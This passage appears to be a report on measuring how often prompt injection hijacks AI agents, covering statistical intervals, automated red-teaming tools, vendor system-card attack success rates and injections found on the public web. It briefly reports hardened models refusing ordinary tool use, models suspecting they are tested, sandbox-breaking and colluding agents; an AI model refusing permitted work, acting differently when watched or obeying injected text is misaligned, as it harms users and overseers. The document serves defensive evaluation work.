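where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 4 successes in 40 attacks, the measured ASR is 10%, but the interval runs from 4% to 23%.

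When a developer reports the share of targets compromised within 250 attempts, the sample size n is the number of targets, not the number of attempts. An attacker may revise an injection 250 times against one target, but the test still produces one result for that target, which is whether any attempt compromised it.

### Thousands of attacks that use the same trick

Rewordings of one attack aren't independent trials either. If a detector recognises a false claim that the user's task is finished, it will probably recognise most other versions of that claim. Statisticians estimate how much information such groups contain with an effective sample size:

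effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of rewordings of each technique, and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If 300 attacks consist of 10 techniques with 30 rewordings each, and r is 0.5, the effective n is only about 19. If no attack succeeds, the upper limit is then about 14% instead of 1%. A tester can't estimate r from a test in which every attack failed, so it is safest to report the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of attacks. When some attacks succeed, the tester can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole techniques instead of individual attacks.

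Repetition also matters when developers use successful attacks to harden a model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal. It kept every attack that worked and trained the model to resist those attacks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and found 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282. PISmith also found slightly more successful attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, 1,783 compared to 1,671.

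He and colleagues then tested the hardened models on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attack methods that neither tool had used. One method was static, and the other two revised each injection over roughly 250 attempts. The table shows how many pairs were compromised by whichever method did best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
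| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but three of the four differences are only one or two pairs. Even for the largest difference, the intervals overlap, at 16% to 43% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 33% to 62% for the one trained on PISmith's. If the collections were equally useful and each comparison were a coin toss, PISmith's would produce the weaker defence in at least three of the four about 31% of the time. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that more successful attacks make a better defence, but it doesn't establish that they make a worse one.

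The proposed explanation is that the tools kept finding the same few techniques. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had an LLM describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring methods. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the methods collected so far explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages of training. PIPETTE, which He and colleagues built to give extra reward for successful attacks that use a new method, reached about 0.60.

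This fits the explanation, but the score depends on an LLM grader. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, He and colleagues haven't checked the grader against human judgement and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. They also picked the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the success rates are for known weak spots, not typical tasks.

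### When the intervals overlap

Small samples make it especially hard to rank defences that all work fairly well. In one experiment, Hagag and colleagues gave web-browsing agents 100 harmful requests. The requests came from the user, so the results concern misuse rather than injection, but the statistical problem is the same. With no defence, 36% of the requests succeeded. That fell to 7% with a security warning in the system prompt, 10% with an LLM monitor, 9% with a guardian agent that also sees earlier actions, and 9% with a "dual LLM" design that keeps outside text away from the main model.

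All four defences clearly helped, but the test can't show whether the warning or the monitor is better. The interval for the warning is 3.4% to 13.7%, and the interval for the monitor is 5.5% to 17.4%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared task by task. But in the best case for the warning, it stopped three requests that the monitor missed and missed none that the monitor stopped, and a split that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 7% and 10% would take about 1,350 tasks for each defence if the tasks weren't matched.

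A developer with only 100 tasks should therefore choose between these defences on other grounds, such as cost, effect on normal work, or perhaps performance against other threats. When one agent in a coding team was working for the attacker, the monitor cut the ASR from 72% to 12%, while the warning lowered it only to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. When two agents colluded, the ASR was 30% with and without the monitor. Hagag and colleagues used attacks fixed in advance and tested each defence by itself, so these results don't show how the four would perform together.

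### Measuring usefulness beside security

Besides the ASR, a test should report task completion with and without an attack, as AgentDojo does, and how many runs the defences stop. In the tests by Kachuee and colleagues, a guard model called AgentDoG cut the overall ASR from 27.1% to 13.0%, but the score for completing harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 25.5%. Stopping half of all runs at random would have produced about the same totals.

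Their own stack lowered the harmless-task score only slightly, to 48.4%. They treated a defence as acceptable if its score stayed above the lower end of the undefended system's 95% interval. This is a weak standard when there are few harmless tasks. ACIArena has 99, and its interval is so wide that a defence could lose almost nine points and still pass. A better test would set in advance the largest loss users would tolerate, then include enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

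An agent's task completion rate without an attack doesn't predict its rate under attack. The detector PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the user needs. Help Net Security reports that under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE's hardened model, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, versus 58.10% with PIPETTE. An attacker could therefore disrupt someone's work by adding suspicious text to that person's documents.

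The number of stopped runs helps explain a low completion rate. The tester should separately count the runs that a defence layer ended, the runs that waited for a user's approval, and the runs in which the agent gave up or ran out of time. A layer that raises too many false alarms needs a different fix from a model that has lost the ability to use its tools.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found an extreme case of the latter. They tested small open models, with and without training against injections, on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They included no real attacks but set the test to add a phrase resembling one to 30% of tool outputs. Mistral-7B completed 50.5% of the tasks without the training. After training with SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer responses that follow the user over those that follow an injection, it completed 1.0%, or one task.

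Much of the damage appeared before the agents had read any outside text. The models trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools at the first step in 46% to 47% of tasks. Models trained with another method, StruQ, produced a malformed action in 69% to 71%. One model refused to find a quarterly report on the grounds that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for listing them.

The 1.0% figure may not hold for agents in general, because the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the loss varied greatly between them. SecAlign lowered Llama-3-8B's completion rate from 86.6% to 63.9%, which is serious but far from total failure. Meta's version of SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 85.6%, though Li and Zhao compared it to the older Llama-3-8B rather than to its own base model.

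The tool format probably matters as well. The agents had to write each action as text in a fixed layout, and a small model trained to expect differently structured prompts may fail at this even if it is otherwise capable. Li and Zhao mention a check that the interface was compatible, but many current agents run on much larger models that their developers train specifically to call tools. The malformed actions are therefore stronger evidence about these combinations of model, training and format than about hardening itself.

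"Completion" may also mean only that a run finished within ten steps, whether or not the result was correct, because the completion rate and the share of tasks that ran out of time add up to 100% for every model. When He and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks without the added phrases, the unhardened Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21%, less than half the rate that Li and Zhao report for its hardened version. This doubt affects the high scores more than the 1.0% score, because an agent that almost never finishes is useless either way.

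He et al. provide some independent support for the concern that hardening can ruin a small agent. Training Llama-3.1-8B to copy correct actions lowered its completion rate from 40.21% to about 16%. But their own training method, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task and gives feedback on individual parts of its output, slightly increased the number of tasks Qwen3-4B completed, from 60 to 63 out of 97. A developer can check whether hardening has damaged an agent by running ordinary tasks on the hardened model with the tools it will use in practice.

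### Unreliable graders and changing models

Ordinary code can check whether a file left the company, but some outcomes require a person or an LLM to judge. If a grader recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, a true success rate a produces an average measured rate of

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader wrongly counts more failures as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second. For example, it could recognise 90% of successes and miscount 30% of failures on the first, but recognise 76% of successes and miscount 16% of failures on the second.

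False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. With a grader that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, a true ASR of 1% is measured as 5.9%. If a new defence reduced the true rate to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement would look minor. Testers can solve the equation for a, but they need to know t and f for each system, so people must check a sample of both the successes and the failures.

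Agreement between graders gives only a rough idea of these errors. The LLM judge that Hagag and colleagues used agreed with itself 95.4% of the time, with a different model 92.5% of the time, and with a person on 91% of 100 cases. That is adequate for distinguishing attack success rates of 72% and 12%, but much less reassuring for comparing 7% and 10%, because the judge could make as many mistakes as there are successful attacks.

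Models can also change without notice during a test, as happened to Yang. Testers should save the model name returned with each response, the date, the prompts, and the version and threshold of every layer. They should also alternate between configurations instead of finishing one before starting the next, and repeat the no-defence test at the end. If the ASR without defences has changed since the first run, a difference between configurations could be due to the model rather than the defences.

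Some developers keep these details secret for security reasons. Kachuee and colleagues don't publish the exact prompts for their guards, because attackers could use them to practise attacks. Without those prompts, another team can test the same design but can't repeat the measurement.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaks of chatbots, but tests of agents can fail in the same ways.

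In one published comparison on Llama 2, a new attack method had an ASR of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if the best of them was harmful, while the older one generated a single answer. If each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one harmful one about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak but with the model set to give more random answers. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Much of its apparent effectiveness may therefore have come from repetition.

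Two tests can also count different things even if they use the same number of attempts. The 160 requests were supposed to be harmful, but some only asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. A test of an agent would have the same flaw if it included an injected request that the user had already authorised. For example, if the calendar assistant forwards an agenda to people the user asked it to inform, it has not been compromised, no matter who wrote the reminder.

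Readers can rarely correct such differences afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. If developers recorded the target, technique, configuration and outcome of every attempt, others could recalculate the ASR for one attempt or for ten, leave out attacks that don't apply to their product, and compare two stacks on the targets both tests included.

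## What developers and government testers report for whole systems

Companies that sell agents publish summary figures rather than a log of every attempt. Most of these figures appear in system cards, the reports companies release with new models. A typical figure is the attack success rate (ASR) for one kind of agent and one kind of attacker.

Anthropic gives the most detailed breakdown. VentureBeat discusses its results for Claude Opus 4.6 in one article and Claude Opus 4.8 in a later one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra and dots, a line of always-on agents that run on it, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises figures for the previous generation. Heaton (2026), in *The safety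 number that was zero until someone tried*, discusses a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, including some for Google's Gemini 4.

In the table, "safeguards" means the layers the developer adds around the model. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks. Where a cell has two figures, they are in the same order as the conditions in that row.

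| System | Kind of agent | Attacker and attempts | Safeguards | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment, each counted | Off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Coding | 200 attempts | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
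| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser | Each attempt counted | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios, attempts not stated | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding, tools, graphical interface | Gray Swan attacks, 1 / 15 attempts | Not stated | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
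| Claude Code auto mode, Aug 2026 | Coding | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | On | 0.00% | Heaton |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Aug 2026 | OpenAI's test environments | GPT-Red, each attack counted | Not stated | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | OpenAI's test environments | GPT-Red, each attack counted | Not stated | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | Coding, tools, computer use | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
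| Dots, Sept 2026 | Email | GPT-Red, 16,600 emails | Confirmation policy on, others not stated | 0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Dec 2026 | Not stated | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | Not stated | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Tool use in 100 scenarios | Adaptive agents, 150 / 320 attempts | Off | 13% / 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

"Not stated" means that the passage reporting the figure leaves out the condition, even if the developer gives it elsewhere. None of the figures comes with the share of harmless tasks that the safeguards blocked. Anthropic does count blocks in real use, and Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But those blocks come from filters for cybersecurity and biology requests, and we can't calculate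 how many remain from the percentage alone.

Each row also describes a single product version, which may soon be replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared eleven weeks after the card for Astra.

Government testers contribute to the table only indirectly. According to TechFeed, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI helped Anthropic and Gray Swan develop the benchmark behind the Gray Swan result for Opus 5. CAISI's contest produced at least one successful attack on each of 13 models, but that doesn't give a rate for any product. The UK institute also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, but knowing this doesn't help a customer without an ASR and the conditions behind it.

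### A browser agent with and without safeguards

Anthropic reports that 31.5% of attempts to hijack a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against Anthropic's attacker, because the model and the kind of agent stayed the same.

Both figures are shares of attempts. Anthropic also reports the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is higher whenever the attacker fails at first and succeeds later. For example, if the attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 environments, a 0.5% success rate would mean about six successes, which could affect as many as six environments, or about 5%.

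The model-only ASR figures for Anthropic's models, taken from different years, rose from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8, more likely because the test was harder than because the models had become much easier to hijack. The older Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.7% on the same test as Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat found that the rate fell with each generation.

In the earlier test, the effect of Anthropic's safeguards depended on their version. On Opus 4.5, the old version lowered the ASR only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved version lowered it to 1.4%. The pattern was similar for three other models, so a customer needs to know which version a "safeguards on" figure refers to. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, so the ASR is the probability of success once the agent has read the injection. Each figure rests on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but at 100 attempts per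 environment these may come from only a few dozen environments.

A safeguard can help less as the model improves. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy reduced the share of runs with unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's data-leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. No attacker caused these outcomes, so they are the agents' mistakes rather than compromises. Still, a developer who quoted Sol's result for Astra would greatly overstate the policy's value.

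### The same model in a code editor and on a screen

Attack success against Opus 4.6 depended more on the kind of agent than on whether safeguards were on. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

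A single attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean very little. Anthropic reports its tests against adaptive attackers separately for coding, computer use and browser use, and the most relevant results for a customer are those for the use closest to their own product.

The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% is large, but if every target were equally easy to compromise, the formula for repeated attempts would predict a much larger one, with over 99% of targets compromised within 25 attempts. Some targets must therefore have been far harder than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. The safeguards protected roughly another fifth, which is a worthwhile gain, but most targets were still compromised.

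An email agent on the same model did much better in a public challenge that the programmer Simon Willison describes. Nobody got it to leak a secret in 6,000 attempts. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. The challenge had one agent and one secret, so the result is weak evidence about attacks with other goals, and we don't know how many of the attempts were skilled. Willison found the result surprising but still advises against production systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

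### Two editions of the Gray Swan benchmark

The table lists an ASR of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra for 15 attempts with Gray Swan's attacks. The two companies ran different tests, so these figures don't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ASR of 20.0% for 15 attempts, and OpenAI's gives it 27.0%. Anthropic's edition of the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026. OpenAI's figure may be higher because the added attacks are harder to resist, or because the companies set up the model differently.

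Sol was tested on both editions, which allows a rough comparison of Astra with Opus 5. On OpenAI's edition, Astra's ASR is 31% of Sol's. If the same ratio held on Anthropic's edition, Astra's ASR would be about 6%, three times Opus 5's. However, OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on and doesn't say whether Sol had them too, so some of Astra's advantage over Sol could come from the safeguards.

Comparisons within one company's results are safer. On Anthropic's edition, the ASR for 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. But an average over 28 scenarios can hide a serious weakness. If the scenarios count equally, an attacker who succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27 would also give an ASR of 2.0%.

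In December 2026, Gray Swan published its own results for many models. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest ASRs, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. That gap is far too large to be an artefact of the test. However, the earlier 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't show that it resists attacks better than the Gemini models, because the attacks may have changed in the meantime.

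UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these figures as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used adaptive agents that could learn from each failure and had up to 320 attempts, so their 34% for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't contradict Gray Swan's 2.3%.

The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector that Shi and colleagues tested, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan has since reported successful attacks too, which shows how quickly a record of no successful attacks can become outdated.

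### Why 97.13% robustness isn't a compromise rate

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the score to a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra. OpenAI measures the average share of attack queries that the model resists, so an average of 2.87% succeeded.

OpenAI's 2.87% score would be an ASR for the calendar assistant, the share of malicious invitations that leak a file, only if OpenAI had tested with the assistant's tools, permissions and other layers, and with an attacker who had the same goal. The rate for emailing the salary spreadsheet to a stranger is zero if the assistant can write only to colleagues. If it can write to anyone and the attacker can send each user 15 invitations, the share of users who lose a file could be far higher than 2.87%. It would be 35% if every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance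 of success. TechRepublic similarly says that the GPT-5.6 figures are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

The score also depends on the attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the ASR for Gray Swan's attacks fell only from 27.0% to 8.5%. The different number of attempts explains little of this gap. If each of Gray Swan's 15 attempts had an equal and independent chance of success, the rate for a single attempt would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5.

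Astra probably learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks in general. It clearly improved against both, but a customer should expect something closer to the threefold improvement when outside attackers write the injections.

The ranking of OpenAI's models depends on the test. GPT-Red had its lowest success rate, 2.94%, against GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Its rate was 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. But Anthropic's card lists Sol as the most robust of the three against Gray Swan's attacks.

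Some older scores can no longer serve as a baseline. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on OpenAI's test of connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls. OpenAI has retired both tests because recent models have saturated them. That is a sensible reason to develop harder tests, but the Astra card doesn't include a final function-call score, so readers can't see how much of the remaining 9% Astra eliminated.

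### Sixteen thousand malicious emails

OpenAI's tests of dots come closer to testing a whole system. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and works through email, Slack and other connected services, often without a new request from the user. GPT-Red wrote emails intended to make a dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. It had information about the dot's task, its tools and the policy on when the dot should ask the user for confirmation, which is more than most real attackers would have.

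Each of 100 runs contained 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the success rate per attack email would be below about 0.02%. But emails in one run share a conversation, and an agent that has just seen dozens of suspicious messages may become more careful. Counting each run as one trial gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of runs with a successful attack.

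OpenAI ran another test that avoids this problem. GPT-Red revised one email over many attempts, and a fresh dot with no memory of earlier versions read each one. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, but they came from only 100 chains of revisions, so the upper limit on the success rate is again about 3% of chains.

Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It also acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. Exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques that used several channels. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks the human testers tried or how many succeeded. The zero in 16,600 covers only GPT-Red's emails, so quoting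 it alone would be misleading about the product.

The runs also contained 33,400 harmless emails. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these the dots wrongly treated as suspicious or how much ordinary work they completed, though it could have measured both in the same runs that measured security.

### Secrecy and outside testing

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, saying that the full version contains information that could help attackers. That justifies withholding detection thresholds, the prompts of guard models and attacks that still work, but not the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. Customers can't interpret the ASR without these conditions, and disclosing them would barely help attackers.

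Developers can also share sensitive details with testers without publishing them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave four private firms an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The firms were looking for jailbreaks, but the same arrangement would let outsiders measure which stage blocks injections.

Tests of Claude Code's auto mode show the value of outside attackers. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an ASR of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for the product, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials. Even if the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of all attacks, the true ASR could have been as high as 4%. The result also can't be used to estimate the success rate of kinds of attack that the sample didn't contain. Heaton's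 criticism is that the 0.00% figure supports a much narrower claim than buyers tend to assume, not that it is dishonest.

Outside testers have interests too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, but it also runs tests with OpenAI and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. There is little sign of favouritism here, since Nvidia's model had the worst injection result. A bigger concern is that developers choose which outside results to put in their own cards.

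Even with better access, independent testers would still face the problem that models may suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A mailbox in which a third of the messages are attacks would make the test obvious, so testers should also run attacks in mailboxes with a realistic amount of malicious mail.

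A report can state what customers need in a few lines. An entry for the calendar assistant, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

> We tested the September version with all layers on. The assistant could open every file and email anyone. The attacker knew the approval policy, but not the detector's threshold, and could send 15 invitations to each of 400 test mailboxes. Code that checked outgoing mail found the salary spreadsheet in messages from 8 mailboxes (2%). In a separate test without the detector and the action gate, the attacker got the spreadsheet from 100 mailboxes (25%). Without attacks, the assistant completed 340 of 400 tasks with all layers on and 352 with the detector and the action gate off.

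A customer whose assistant can email only colleagues would know that the 2% figure doesn't apply to them. Another developer could repeat the test with the same number of attempts and compare results. An attacker would learn little except that repeated attempts sometimes succeed.

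## How often agents are compromised in use

The calendar assistant in that example leaked the salary spreadsheet from 2% of the test mailboxes, but the tester had sent 15 malicious invitations to each one. Most real mailboxes probably receive none. To estimate how many users actually lose a file, the developer also needs to know how often the assistant runs and how often it meets an attack:

expected compromises = runs × share of runs that meet an attack × ASR against those attacks

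Suppose users start a million runs a day, 1 run in 10,000 is attacked, and 1% of those attacks get through the deployed defences. Then 100 runs a day are attacked, and one of them ends in a compromise. The table shows how the number of compromises changes when these factors change tenfold.

| Change | Runs per day | Share that meet an attack | ASR | Compromises per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
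| More use | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 |
| More attacks | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Weaker stack | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |
| Stronger stack | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| More use, more attacks, weaker stack | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Developers can count their runs exactly, but they usually have to guess the share that meet an attack. If that share and the ASR could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated number of compromised runs could be wrong by a factor of 100.

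The ASR also has to be the rate for one exposed run. With Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5, using the rate for 15 attempts instead of one would make the estimate ten times too high.

A single ASR can also hide which attacks cause the harm. Suppose 99 of the 100 exposed runs each day meet a crude prank that works 0.1% of the time, and the other meets a targeted attack that works 30% of the time. The expected number of compromises is 99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.3, or about 0.4 a day, and the targeted attack accounts for three quarters of that.

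### Why real attackers differ from testers

In a benchmark, every target faces the same number of attacks, and every attack has a harmful goal. Google points out that real attackers tend to weigh the benefits of an attack against the effort and resources it takes. Injection used to be a poor choice because it was difficult and a hijacked assistant often couldn't carry out the attacker's task reliably.

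For the same reason, attackers prefer weak targets. Suppose two assistants have the same number of users, and an attack succeeds 1% of the time on one and 10% of the time on the other. If attackers chose at random, the average ASR would be 5.5%. If they all chose the weaker assistant, it would be 10%, and users of the stronger one would rarely be attacked. If the weaker assistant's developer then fixed it, attackers might move to the other one, which would be compromised more often even though it hadn't changed. A low field compromise rate can therefore mean either that a product is secure or that attackers have found an easier target.

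Attackers also reuse attacks that work, so compromises tend to arrive in clusters. An average of one compromise a day could come from separate attacks that each catch one user, or from one campaign a year that catches 365 users. If the attacks are separate, 90 days without a compromise would be practically impossible. But if campaigns arrive at random, averaging one a year, the chance of 90 days without one is e^(−90/365), or 78%, so a quarter without compromises would be very weak evidence of security.

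Shared infrastructure can make the clusters larger. Researchers at Zenity Labs attacked one publicly accessible agent on Amazon's AgentCore platform and from there reached every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The attack was a demonstration, but it shows why counting each compromised agent as an independent event can be badly wrong.

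### Injections on the public web

The best data on exposure come from web pages, because anyone can search them. Google searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It looked first for well-known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore instructions. Most pages that a phrase search finds are harmless, such as security articles that quote injections, so Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results.

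Detections in the malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of detections, so the increase could be a few detections or thousands. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. The attempts were mostly unsophisticated, and many looked like website authors' experiments or pranks.

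For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After a partly manual review, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. An agent that read 20 random pages per run would encounter an injected page in about 1.6 of every 10,000 runs, close to the assumption in the worked example.

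However, few of these injections could cause a compromise. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Site owners used thousands of others to try to protect their content or identify bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database.

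Injections that sought data or contained commands appeared on at most 151 pages, or 1.3% of the total. If the same share applied to the archive, about two runs in a million would encounter one. At a million runs a day and an ASR of 1%, that would mean one compromise about every seven weeks. If every injection counted as an attack, there would be one or two compromises a day.

Even this is only a rough illustration, because agents don't read random pages. Injections are rarer on the most popular sites, and about 45% of those in the archive were in HTTP headers, technical data sent along with a page, which many agents probably never read. On the other hand, a phrase search of the archive misses politely worded requests and any injections that sites show only to AI agents. The archive contains no private email or calendars, so it can't be used to estimate how many malicious invitations the calendar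 assistant receives.

Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found shared templates across several domains and took them as a sign of organised tooling. Copying from public examples could produce the same pattern, and neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

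Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The closed-source models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs and the small open ones in 4.2%. These rates can't serve as the ASR in the formula, because the models had no tools and following an injection could mean something as harmless as answering in German.

### Correcting an alarm rate

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses alarms from the security company's own detection systems. Alarms on long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short ones barely changed. A summary by Check Point Research describes the long-prompt alarms as "approaching 1% of observed prompts in May", but this may be a share of long prompts only, because the report's chart has separate rates for short and long prompts.

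Check Point Research infers that indirect injection is growing, because long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents and tool outputs. This is plausible, but it does not report the number of prompts or the detector's error rates. The detector may flag harmless text, and a real attack may fail because the model ignores it or another layer blocks it. The count also excludes attacks that the detector missed.

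If a detector has a known detection rate d and false-positive rate f, a developer can estimate the share p of items that are malicious from the alarm rate a. Alarms come from both kinds of item, so a = p × d + (1 − p) × f. Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (d − f)

The table applies this to an alarm rate of 1%. The error rates are invented, since Check Point Research doesn't give its own.

| False-positive rate | Estimated malicious share if d is 80% | Estimated malicious share if d is 40% |
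|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.13% | 2.26% |
| 0.5% | 0.63% | 1.27% |
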